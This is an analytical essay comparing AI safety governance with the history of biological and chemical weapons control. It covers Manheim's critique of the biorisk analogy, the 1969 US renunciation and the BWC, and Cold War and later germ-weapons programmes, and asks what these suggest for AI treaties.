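# Comparing AI safety policy with the control of biological and chemical weapons

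## What is being compared, and how to test the comparison

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy often look to older dangerous technologies for guidance. Nuclear weapons are the most common comparison. Writers have also taken ideas for treaties, inspections, graded safety rules and bans on research from the control of biological and chemical weapons and from laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

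### The weapons and the models

A biological weapon uses germs, or poisons made by living things, to sicken or kill people, animals or crops. In 2001 an attacker in the United States killed five people by mailing letters containing anthrax bacteria. Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, but a contagious agent such as the smallpox virus can do far more harm than the amount released would suggest.

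Chemical weapons poison their victims and do not multiply. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a liquid nerve agent. The cult had planned to spray the sarin as a mist, but its members instead pierced plastic bags of it with umbrella tips and let it leak onto the carriage floors, killing fourteen people. The original plan could have killed hundreds and perhaps thousands, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026).

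The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans germ and toxin weapons but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons and has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Vaccine makers grow lethal germs, and ordinary factories use toxic chemicals. Because these materials are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses, neither treaty could work as a plain list of forbidden substances. Under both treaties, whether an agent is banned depends on the purpose for which someone holds it, a rule called the general purpose criterion.

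On the AI side, most of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over a vast body of text, and developers then train the model further on human ratings and set tasks. The finished numbers, called the model's weights, fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. "Compute" means the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, and also the chips that do the calculation.

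A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, writes that policymakers care about these models because they could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. She reviewed 43 works and found several that treat chips as the AI counterpart of uranium, a physical input that governments can track. The nuclear analogy fits model weights badly, because nobody can duplicate a bomb by copying a file. Germs are a closer match, since one vial can seed any number of cultures, but a stolen model still needs chips to run, while a germ needs only a host or a broth.

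### Three uses, and a separate question

People put the comparison with biological weapons to three different uses, and a fact that ruins one may leave the others untouched.

Some critics use the comparison to accuse AI companies of creating a danger in the name of safety, much as weapons scientists have grown lethal agents in the name of defence. Whether the accusation is fair depends on how much the companies' own work adds to the danger and on what would happen if they stopped.

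Other people want a model for treaties. Hatz lists the BWC and CWC among the agreements that scholars study for ideas about limiting military AI. For a treaty, motives matter less than verification, the methods by which each party checks that the others comply, and software is hard to check.

The comparison also serves as a model for overseeing research. Biologists work under four biosafety levels, which set precautions according to the germ and the work being done. They have also argued for years over gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger properties. Anthropic, which makes Claude, grades the precautions for its models in AI Safety Levels. Transformer compares the third to a biosafety level 3 laboratory, where researchers might handle tuberculosis or anthrax. When the comparison is used this way, the pressing question is whether a developer can tell how dangerous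 a model is, and contain it, before it reaches the outside world.

Whether AI helps people make biological weapons has to be tested directly, because no analogy can answer it. The evidence in early 2026 was mixed. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting from the non-profit SecureBio. But when another non-profit, Active Site, asked 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks, only 5 to 7 percent finished the three core ones, and novices with a chatbot did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't rule out that later models help more.

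Whether a model could greatly help a poisoner is a separate question from whether the BWC is a good pattern for an AI treaty. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Anthropic tests its models for biological skill when it decides which safety level to apply, and those levels are named after the biosafety levels used in laboratories.

### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, argued against the comparison in a blog post, *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024). By "biorisk" he means natural disease and laboratory accidents as well as weapons. He grants that comparing the two fields can be useful, but he thinks the differences far outweigh the similarities. He groups the differences under three headings.

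Manheim argues that a pathogen's "attack surface", the set of points at which a threat can do damage, consists of one kind of target, the body of its host. Bodies change slowly, have evolved defences, and are better understood each year. AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, courts, politics and the economy as well as through bodies, and most of these were not built to withstand attack. One commenter objected that pathogens also strike farms and ecosystems. Manheim replied that crops and animals are hosts too, so the same reasoning covers them. Another commenter doubted that any immunologist would call immunology well understood. Manheim conceded that biologists often cannot predict an answer, but said they have trusted, if expensive, ways of finding it out, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it.

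He uses "mitigation" to mean everything that limits the damage. For disease, this includes health systems, decades of work on laboratory accidents, and an international ban on biological weapons that he says only a few small, failed efforts have breached in recent decades. That period leaves out the Soviet Union's huge weapons programme, which it ran after signing the ban. For AI, he saw at most a few thousand people working on the problem, tens of millions of dollars a year, and remedies that were almost entirely theoretical. His spending comparison is lopsided because it sets all the world's health spending, which he puts in the tens of trillions of dollars, against the budget of a specialist field. A fairer comparison would use only government spending on biosecurity.

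Manheim's last heading is "standards". Doctors and laboratories must report certain diseases and know which body to report them to. Clear rules exist for handling pathogens, and researchers mostly accept them because the rules protect them too. In AI, he wrote, nobody knew what to report or to whom, no standards governed building risky new systems, and many researchers opposed having any.

New laws have made part of that last complaint out of date. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Much of the rest of the complaint still holds. No treaty bans the development of dangerous AI systems, and a duty to publish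 a safety framework is much weaker than a common standard for what the framework must achieve.

### The reply in the comments

The sharpest response came from a commenter who calls himself Steve. He accepted the list of differences but objected to adding them up, as though the total could show how alike two subjects are overall. Whether Steve and David are alike, for example, has no answer without a topic. They are extremely alike in a conversation about the anatomy of animals, but probably not very alike in one about films or exercise. Steve thought the same of AI and biorisk, where a difference may undermine one point that somebody is making and have no effect on another.

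Manheim agreed that careful reasoners can separate the similarities from the differences, but he complained that people weren't doing so. He did not object to saying that AI resembles biological weapons in that countries will pursue both for their apparent power without seeing the danger if control fails. But he strongly opposed the unqualified claim that AI "needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are". He also suggested a softer title for his post that included "often unhelpful", which Steve called an improvement.

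By this point Manheim and Steve hardly disagree about logic. Steve's condition for a good comparison is that it states the feature AI and the older danger share, and every comparison Manheim accepts meets it. Manheim ends his post by calling the differences "a reminder and a caution", and says they are not on their own a reason to reject similar policies. The remaining disagreement is about how far a loose comparison misleads its audience, which is a factual question.

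### Whether comparisons change minds

In *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI. His list includes weapons of mass destruction and a toxin that pollutes society, but no pathogen. Maas argues that metaphors influence policy at every stage from invention to the courtroom. For example, he says the American military helped bring about US Cyber Command by calling the internet "cyberspace", another domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space. The example is suggestive, but a military with large networks to defend might have set up such a command whatever it called the internet.

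Maas relies on an experiment about crime as evidence that metaphors affect opinion. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city. The report called crime a beast for some readers and a virus for others, but the statistics were the same. Readers of the beast version more often proposed catching and jailing criminals, while readers of the virus version leaned more towards schooling and poverty relief. The metaphor shifted the share of enforcement answers by 18 to 22 percent, a bigger difference than the one between Republicans and Democrats. When asked what had influenced them, participants pointed to the statistics. Maas cautions that enforcement was the majority answer under both metaphors.

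Later studies disagreed about whether the finding holds. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and in two of the experiments they also recorded people's views before the reading. They designed the last experiment to be large enough to detect even a small effect. They found no metaphor effect. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement whatever the wording. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), which recoded the answers and reported a reliable effect. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also found an effect, while citing evidence that it is weaker among readers who know the subject.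 Results are just as mixed in framing research generally. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of experiments on welfare and similar issues, reports that about 30 percent found clear effects and 9 percent found none, while most of the others gave mixed results.

Experiments suggest that what an article says about AI affects readers' views more than whether it uses human-like wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues had Americans read articles about AI in two versions, one with human-like wording ("how they think") and one without. On twelve of thirteen measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions. A separate group of 97 people read articles on the dangers of AI, and afterwards had a more negative view of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. One passage in those articles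 compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, but there were so many explicit warnings around it that the comparison's own effect can't be isolated.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) comes closer to testing metaphor. People who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than people who read about it as social progress. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating it, though this tests the effect of information as much as framing.

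Manheim's worry is plausible, more so for a general audience than for specialists. But none of these experiments used a comparison between AI and biological weapons, and nobody has measured how large the effect is.

### A test in four steps

Steve's point about logic and Manheim's about sloppy use together suggest a routine for handling any argument from the history of weapons or pathogens to AI:

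1. Name the historical case.
2. Find what caused its outcome.
3. Ask whether AI shares that cause.
4. Ask whether the conclusion depends on it.

Having to name a specific case rules out many comparisons. "Biorisk" is too broad to count as one case, since it covers influenza, a careless technician and a state weapons programme. Manheim himself told Transformer that "biorisk is not one thing".

The second step is the hardest, because we can't rerun history. Hatz gives a good example in the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Some scholars say the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a scheme to lock in American dominance. Others blame a mix of Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. If the first account is right, a fairer offer might have succeeded, and people drafting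 an AI treaty should work on fairness. Under the second account, even a fairer offer might have failed.

A "no" at the third step doesn't always invalidate an argument. Hatz found that scholars often use the nuclear comparison for purposes that require little similarity: to borrow a vocabulary, to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously, or to learn what would fail. Finding that an old policy worked for reasons absent in AI also teaches us something useful about AI. That is why the fourth step is separate from the third.

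One could argue that AI companies will keep their voluntary safety rules, since biologists follow theirs without much policing. Manheim reports that decades of effort have greatly reduced the rate of accidents in laboratories that handle pathogens. He suggests that researchers follow the rules out of self-interest, because anyone who ignores them may be the first to fall ill. This is only one possible explanation, since employers and funders also enforce rules, and Manheim admits that researchers often ignore the weaker requirements that cover merely speculative dangers. One way to test it would be to look at rules that protect outsiders rather than the researchers themselves. If researchers follow those just as faithfully, self-interest is the wrong explanation.

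Suppose biological laboratories police themselves because their workers fear infection. AI companies largely lack that motive. An engineer who skips a safety test does not risk infection, the harm may fall on strangers, and the employer saves time. The prediction that AI companies will police themselves depends entirely on that fear, so it fails. The same laboratories also support a more modest conclusion, that precautions should increase with the danger of what is being handled. This does not depend on fear of infection, so it still applies to AI, but someone other than the engineer would have to check that the precautions are followed.

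## How states came to ban biological weapons, 1925–1975

Governments banned biological weapons in two stages. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, they promised not to use biological weapons in war. In the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, they promised not to possess them. The biggest change between the two treaties was the United States' decision in 1969 to give up the biological arsenal it had spent 25 years building, without asking any other country to do the same. Its reasons matter to anyone who hopes to model an AI treaty on the BWC.

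### A promise not to strike first

Poison gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol was mainly a response to gas. Poland's delegate persuaded the conference to add "bacteriological methods of warfare", although no army had yet used germs on any scale. The protocol banned the use of both kinds of weapon in war but left governments free to invent, manufacture and store them.

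Many governments narrowed the promise further when they ratified it. France, the Soviet Union and Britain, among others, attached reservations, which are formal statements limiting what a state agrees to. They would observe the ban only towards other countries that had joined, and only until an enemy or one of its allies broke it. Because these states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, they had a reason to keep chemical and biological weapons. In practice the protocol became a promise not to use them first, and governments could make that promise while building up large stockpiles.

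The protocol did even less to restrain countries that had not ratified it. Japan signed but did not ratify until 1970, and in the early 1940s its army spread plague in Chinese towns by dropping infected fleas from aircraft. The United States also signed but took half a century to ratify. It started a germ weapons programme during the Second World War, and by the 1960s it had a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, neither of which broke any treaty.

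### The American review of 1969

Melvin Laird, defence secretary under President Richard Nixon, asked for a review of the US biological and chemical weapons programmes in April 1969. He expected public criticism of them to grow, according to Wampler (2001) in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve agent trial. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the study in May. Nixon admitted in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that there had been no such review for more than 15 years and that the programmes lacked direction.

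In October the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, condensed the arguments into ten pages. They called germ weapons cheap and said they were extremely potent, since a small amount could spread infection over hundreds of square miles. But nobody could predict the effects well or confine them to the target. Germs also decay in storage, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus meant for enemy crops, cost $800,000 a year.

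The staff concluded that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". They would take effect too late as a reply to a germ attack, because the victim would have to notice the attack, strike back and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. They would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. Germs chosen to sicken rather than kill promised an advantage only to a country that struck first, against a poor and unprepared enemy that could not hit back.

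The options ranged from a full arsenal to research for defence only. Laird's office recommended the latter, and every other agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Someone added that exception to the typed summary by hand.

Scientists had been pushing the same way. Wampler describes a memo in which Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, passed on a presidential panel's recommendation to renounce offensive germ warfare and destroy the stocks. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson sent Kissinger, a former colleague, papers on the high risk and limited use of the weapons. Meselson also worried that they would spread. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford, and it stood to lose if it showed poorer countries how to kill on a similar scale for much less money. The council's summary noted that almost any industrial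 country could make the agents, but its drafters didn't use this as an argument for giving them up. The fear of cheap weapons was therefore part of the debate, though it is hard to judge how much it influenced the final decision.

### What Nixon gave up, and what he kept

The best evidence about motive is how differently the review treated chemical weapons. The United States held about 30,000 tons of chemical agent. Nerve agents act quickly, and the threat of them forces an enemy to fight in masks and heavy clothing. The Soviet Union also had a chemical arsenal, which American officials thought was better than their own. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation but gave up germ weapons completely, even as a reply to a germ attack. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (National Security Council, 1969), which Kissinger signed on 25 November, records these decisions. Nixon also repeated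 an earlier promise not to use lethal chemicals first and extended it to chemicals that only disable, but he exempted tear gas and herbicides, which his forces were using in Vietnam.

So the more use the armed forces had for a weapon, the less Nixon restricted it. Public anger alone can't explain this, because much of it concerned chemical weapons. The nuclear arsenal alone can't explain it either, because some officials had argued that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack too, and Nixon kept chemical weapons anyway. Having nuclear weapons as a substitute made it easier to give up germs, but the low opinion of germs as weapons seems to have mattered more.

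Politics still strengthened the case for renunciation. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. DuBridge wanted wide publicity for any renunciation, to overcome public cynicism. The day after the announcement, Wampler recounts, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, the previous president, could not have achieved it. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs, so historians have to infer the motives from memos, which record the arguments people made but not which ones persuaded the president.

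Although the weapons were called useless, they could probably have killed a great many people. The programme had "finally reached fruition" just when Nixon ended it, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the programme's history. In trials over the Pacific during the 1960s, the military had released germs from aircraft and infected caged monkeys on barges far downwind. The officials doubted only whether a government that already had nuclear weapons could gain anything by using germ weapons. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Jonathan Tucker studied the decision and its unintended consequences (*A Farewell to Germs*, 2002). One plausible consequence is that foreign governments misread a judgement about American needs as a judgement that germ weapons did not work.

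Nixon's announcement left out toxins, which come from organisms but behave like chemicals because they do not multiply. Officials disagreed about whether the new policy's rules for biological or chemical weapons covered them. Wampler lists the stock as 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of a bacterial poison that disables its victims, and tiny research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought only the disabling poison was worth further research. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff advised classing toxins as chemicals and deciding their future by how useful they were. Nixon renounced them too in February 1970, and again the military had little to lose. A Senate inquiry in 1975 found that the Central Intelligence Agency had quietly kept a small store of agents in defiance of the order.

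### The text of the convention

Britain had started the diplomacy in August 1968, when it proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. It followed with a draft treaty in 1969. Nixon acknowledged in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* that only Canada had backed the draft before his announcement. The Soviet Union wanted one treaty for both kinds of weapon but changed its mind in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers put forward identical drafts. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of treaties that might serve as models for AI, points out that the resulting convention was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction.

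Article I bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to use them for hostile purposes. It doesn't mention the use of these weapons, which the Geneva Protocol already covered, but members agreed in 1996 that using them would also break the convention.

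The wording about justification is known as the general purpose criterion. Under it, a vaccine maker may grow anthrax bacteria, but an army that grows the same strain to fill bombs breaks the treaty. Quantity is a clue to purpose, since a vaccine trial might need a few vials but not a few tons. Because the drafters avoided a list of forbidden germs, the ban covers organisms that nobody had discovered or built in 1972, and a government can't escape it by altering a strain. But the criterion also makes violations hard to prove. Someone who finds anthrax in a tank still has to work out what it is for, and research into defence can look much like research into attack.

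The next five articles set out what members must do:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| II | Destroy existing weapons, or convert them to peaceful use, within nine months of the treaty taking effect |
| III | Give no such weapons to anyone, and help no state or international organisation to get them |
| IV | Take whatever national measures are needed to stop people making or holding the weapons on the country's territory |
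| V | Consult and cooperate with other members to solve problems |
| VI | If a member suspects a breach, it may complain to the UN Security Council with its evidence; all members must cooperate with any investigation the council begins |

Article IV matters because the treaty binds only governments, so national laws are needed to bind private groups and individual scientists. Britain passed its law in 1974, but the United States did not pass one until 1990. Article VI has a more serious weakness, because five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could veto any action by the Security Council. Either superpower could therefore block an investigation of itself. Britain's draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged germ attacks, but the superpowers dropped that provision.

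### Why the drafters left out inspections

Britain had conceded in its 1968 paper that verification was not technically possible at the time. A germ factory can be small and look like a vaccine plant. A government can also destroy its stock before an inspection and grow a new one afterwards, so counting weapons, as the superpowers later did with missiles, would prove little. The British argued that a ban without inspections was better than none, and that a joint treaty covering chemical weapons as well could take many years. The chemical treaty was in fact not signed until 1993.

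The Americans had a further reason to accept this. They had already renounced their own germ weapons, so a treaty required them to give up almost nothing more, and they did not believe that a country that cheated would gain much. The National Security Council's 1969 summary described intelligence about foreign programmes as very limited and called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable", yet it recommended only a defence programme. The US government was willing not to know what the Soviet Union had because it thought the answer would make little military difference. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors on its soil throughout this period.

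If the BWC lacked inspections because nobody knew how to do them, the people designing an AI treaty should ask whether AI is easier to inspect. If the reason was instead that cheating seemed pointless, better inspection technology would not have changed the decision, and an AI treaty without inspections would be far riskier than the BWC looked in 1972. Wasil and colleagues argue that AI's potential strategic value will probably make effective verification necessary for any agreement.

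### Would governments give up AI for the same reasons?

Judging by the 1969 papers, the United States renounced germ weapons, and the treaty followed, mainly because officials saw little use in these weapons and had nuclear weapons to fall back on. The same is not true of AI, so the ban on germ weapons is not good evidence that governments will agree to ban advanced AI.

AI is worth far more to governments and companies than biological weapons were. The United States gave up a programme with no commercial sales, and within a few years it had converted Fort Detrick's weapons laboratories to cancer research and the Pine Bluff plant to the study of poisons. AI companies sell their models to the public and to other businesses, and the largest technology firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the data centres behind them. Armed forces want AI for reading intelligence, finding targets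 and attacking computer networks. A government that stopped AI development unilaterally would expect to fall behind in both wealth and military strength. Nixon still had nuclear weapons when he gave up biological ones, but that government would have no obvious substitute for AI.

One of the lesser reasons for the ban applies better to AI. Meselson feared that American research would give countries that could not afford nuclear weapons a cheap means of mass killing. A leading AI power might fear the same about a model that helps people make biological weapons, because anyone with the weights can copy it. That fear could support a narrow agreement to keep such models from spreading, but it would not by itself persuade that power to stop building powerful models for its own use.

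James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), thinks calls for an international AI agreement are premature. He says agreement requires a shared sense of threat, such as the United States and the Soviet Union had after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he sees no sign of one today. The American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 does not fit this view well. Washington acted alone, at a time when its officials could not describe the threat. States need less fear to give up a weapon that is worth little to them. But this doesn't help the case for an AI treaty much, because AI is worth a lot to its owners, who would need a strong shared fear before they agreed to limit it.

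The Soviet Union signed the BWC even though it valued germ weapons enough to expand its programme in secret after joining. The lack of inspections made signing easy, since the Soviet Union could enjoy a member's good reputation while keeping its weapons, and the United States had already disarmed. The low value of germ weapons therefore helps to explain why the United States kept its promise better than it explains why countries signed. AI powers might also sign a ban that has no verification, and their signatures would be weak evidence of what they intended to do.

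Ideas of national interest can change, too. The American biological weapons programme was still growing in 1959. By 1969 the germs were no weaker, but officials had reconsidered what a country could do with a weapon it couldn't control. Some people who want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, hope for a similar change. They argue that a system nobody can control would be worthless to the government that built it, however powerful it was. Manheim accepted much the same parallel between AI and biological weapons.

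If leaders came to believe this, they might give up superintelligence for much the same reason that Nixon gave up biological weapons, and they could keep the weaker AI systems they already had as a substitute. But stopping short of superintelligence would be difficult. Nixon could end the weapons programme and keep every vaccine, because the peaceful work did not need the bombs. An AI company earns more with each improvement to its models, and nobody knows which improvement would make a system uncontrollable. A government would have to stop while the next improvement still looked profitable, because of a danger that its own experts disputed.

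## Weapons work done in the name of defence, 1972–2001

The BWC allows biodefence, meaning research to protect people against germ attack, but it gives nobody the power to check what a country does under that name. The Soviet Union used this gap to build the largest germ weapons programme in history. In the late 1990s American agencies ran secret projects that they called defensive, though some officials thought one of them broke the treaty. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters worked in the US Army's biodefence laboratory.

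### The Soviet programme's civilian cover

Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat within about two years of signing the BWC. Officially, it was a state drug company. It did make vaccines and antibiotics, which gave it an innocent reason to hire microbiologists and run large fermentation plants. But many of its institutes secretly developed weapons for the Ministry of Defence, which also had its own biological laboratories.

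Much of what outsiders know about Biopreparat comes from people who left it. Kanatjan Alibekov, its first deputy chief, moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He put Biopreparat's staff at more than 30,000 at its peak, and the staff of the whole programme at about 60,000. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), a New York Times report, says only that it employed tens of thousands. There may be no exact figure, because the programme kept its workers ignorant of one another's projects, so even a senior manager saw only part of it. Any count also depends on whether it includes people who made ordinary medicines at the same sites. Defectors also have an incentive to exaggerate the strength of their former employer.

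Alibek said he had believed for years that Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons was a trick and that the Americans were still making them in secret. If his account is true, some of the people who built the Soviet arsenal thought of it as a defence.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Officials told residents that tainted meat was the cause. Posters warned against sick animals and uninspected meat, and officials seized and burned such meat at checkpoints on the roads from the south. When news reached the Western press early in 1980, American intelligence analysts re-examined satellite images from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city, according to the National Security Archive, a research group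 that collects declassified documents.

In 1988 Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 cases, 64 of them fatal, and said that all the victims had eaten infected meat. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had lobbied against germ weapons in 1969, heard them with several colleagues, who like him found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Soviet officials had turned down his earlier requests to bring independent scientists to the city, and he had tried again in 1986. He did not get there until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

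The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) draws on other sources. The Russian government had used KGB files to compile a list of 68 dead so that it could compensate their families. Pathologists had notes on 42 autopsies, and the gravestones gave names and dates. The team also interviewed relatives and survivors to find out where each victim had spent the first week of April.

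They then mapped 66 patients at their probable daytime locations. Fifty-seven were in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it. Those classes began on Monday 2 April, which helped to fix the date of exposure. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the strip that day, and on no other day between the start of the classes and the first illnesses. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax escaped from Compound 19 during the day on 2 April.

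They did not find out what the laboratory had been doing. Officials there said they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine and knew of no leak. A vaccine laboratory may hold anthrax under the BWC, so even a proven leak did not prove a breach of the treaty. Alibek, who had heard the story second-hand, told Frontline, an American documentary series, that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He also guessed that a wind towards the city could have killed hundreds of thousands.

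### Defectors, an admission and failed inspections

Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar, recalls in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that American analysts had suspected the Sverdlovsk compound since the mid-1970s because satellite photographs showed tall incinerator stacks, cold stores, animal pens and double fences. But the photographs were not enough to make the Soviet Union confess. The first inside account came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Alibek defected three years later. Wasil and colleagues count the case as a failure of the BWC because defectors, rather than the treaty's own procedures, exposed the programme.

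Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's president in 1991, was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In April 1992 he banned further work on biological weapons, and in May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". But the chairman of the committee he had created to oversee disarmament then said publicly that he doubted this explanation.

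That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open biological sites to one another under what became known as the trilateral process. Leitenberg describes four visits to Russian sites in 1993. Three of the sites had huge fermentation capacity, which the Soviet Union had kept ready for making germs in the run-up to a war. The fourth was a research institute with no production lines or storage bunkers. An experienced American visitor concluded from the order of its laboratories that it, too, belonged to a weapons programme. He may well have been right, but a government would struggle to prove a treaty violation from the layout alone.

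The three countries never agreed on visits to military sites. Russia would not open its Defence Ministry's laboratories, and it wanted access to Western drug companies in return for what it had already shown. The process gradually ended in the mid-1990s. Jonathan Tucker wrote in 2004 that the ministry's laboratories were still closed to Western scientists (*Biological Threat Assessment*).

### Three secret American projects

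On 4 September 2001, Miller and colleagues disclosed three American projects that imitated steps an enemy would take to make germ weapons. Officials called this kind of work "threat assessment".

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran the first, Clear Vision, from 1997 to 2000. It had heard that at least one country was trying to buy a small Soviet-designed germ bomb. Its spies tried and failed to get one, so the agency had a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, test a replica loaded with harmless substitutes for germs. The replica lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb would need.

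In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy, to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The factory ran, but it made only a harmless substitute for a weapons agent.

Project Jefferson, run by the Defense Intelligence Agency, was still a plan at the time. Russian scientists had reported altering anthrax bacteria so that Russia's vaccine no longer protected hamsters, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether the American vaccine would work. Russia repeatedly promised a sample but never sent it, so the agency decided to recreate the strain. According to Leitenberg, the army's main biodefence institute had earlier declined to repeat the experiment because doing so might infringe the BWC. The Pentagon gave the project final approval in October 2001.

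Officials defended the projects as protective research, which the BWC permits, and said the country could not prepare for weapons it did not understand. The memorandum that carried out Nixon's 1969 decision had also allowed research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where necessary for defence. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House cleared Clear Vision on these grounds, and Pentagon lawyers cleared Jefferson.

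Critics thought the officials had misread the treaty. Its first article allows germs for peaceful purposes, but has no such exception for weapons and delivery equipment "designed" for hostile use. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, the Australian security scholar Christian Enemark concludes from this difference in wording that Clear Vision broke the treaty. He argues that design is a property of the object, whatever its owner means to do with it. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. He thinks Bacchus was questionable at best, since it produced everything needed for a weapon except a dangerous germ. Jefferson came closer to being legal, because it aimed to test a vaccine against a threat that Russian scientists had described in print.

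The strict reading makes practical sense, because if a good motive made it legal to build a bomb, a country could build every component of an arsenal and call each one a test. Enemark cites James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, as saying that the treaty was never meant to allow delivery devices for defence. Yet Leonard had told the New York Times in 2001 that the secret research, as reporters described it to him, was "foolish, but not illegal". A replica without a fuse may also fall short of being a weapon. The legal question is still open, partly because no court or treaty body has ruled on it.

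Foreign governments had less reason than American lawyers to trust the stated purpose. The United States had left the projects out of its annual declarations, which are meant to reassure other BWC members, and Tucker thinks Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same work in secret. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, in Arms Control Today, cites a European official who said other countries would now find it much easier to pass off their own work as biodefence. Tucker calls the wider problem a "biological security dilemma". A country that cannot judge its rival's intentions will react to the rival's capabilities, so genuinely defensive work can prompt other countries to start their own programmes.

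### The anthrax letters

The first anthrax letters were posted two weeks after the New York Times story. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, and the government later paid him millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit. In 2008 the government named a different suspect, Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for decades on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick. Ivins had killed himself that July, before prosecutors could charge him, so no jury heard the evidence.

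The FBI based its case against Ivins partly on genetic evidence that the anthrax in the letters shared several rare mutations with the anthrax in a flask he looked after. Investigators also pointed to unexplained late nights in his laboratory and suggested that he had wanted to rescue a troubled vaccine programme. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, saying that he had acted alone.

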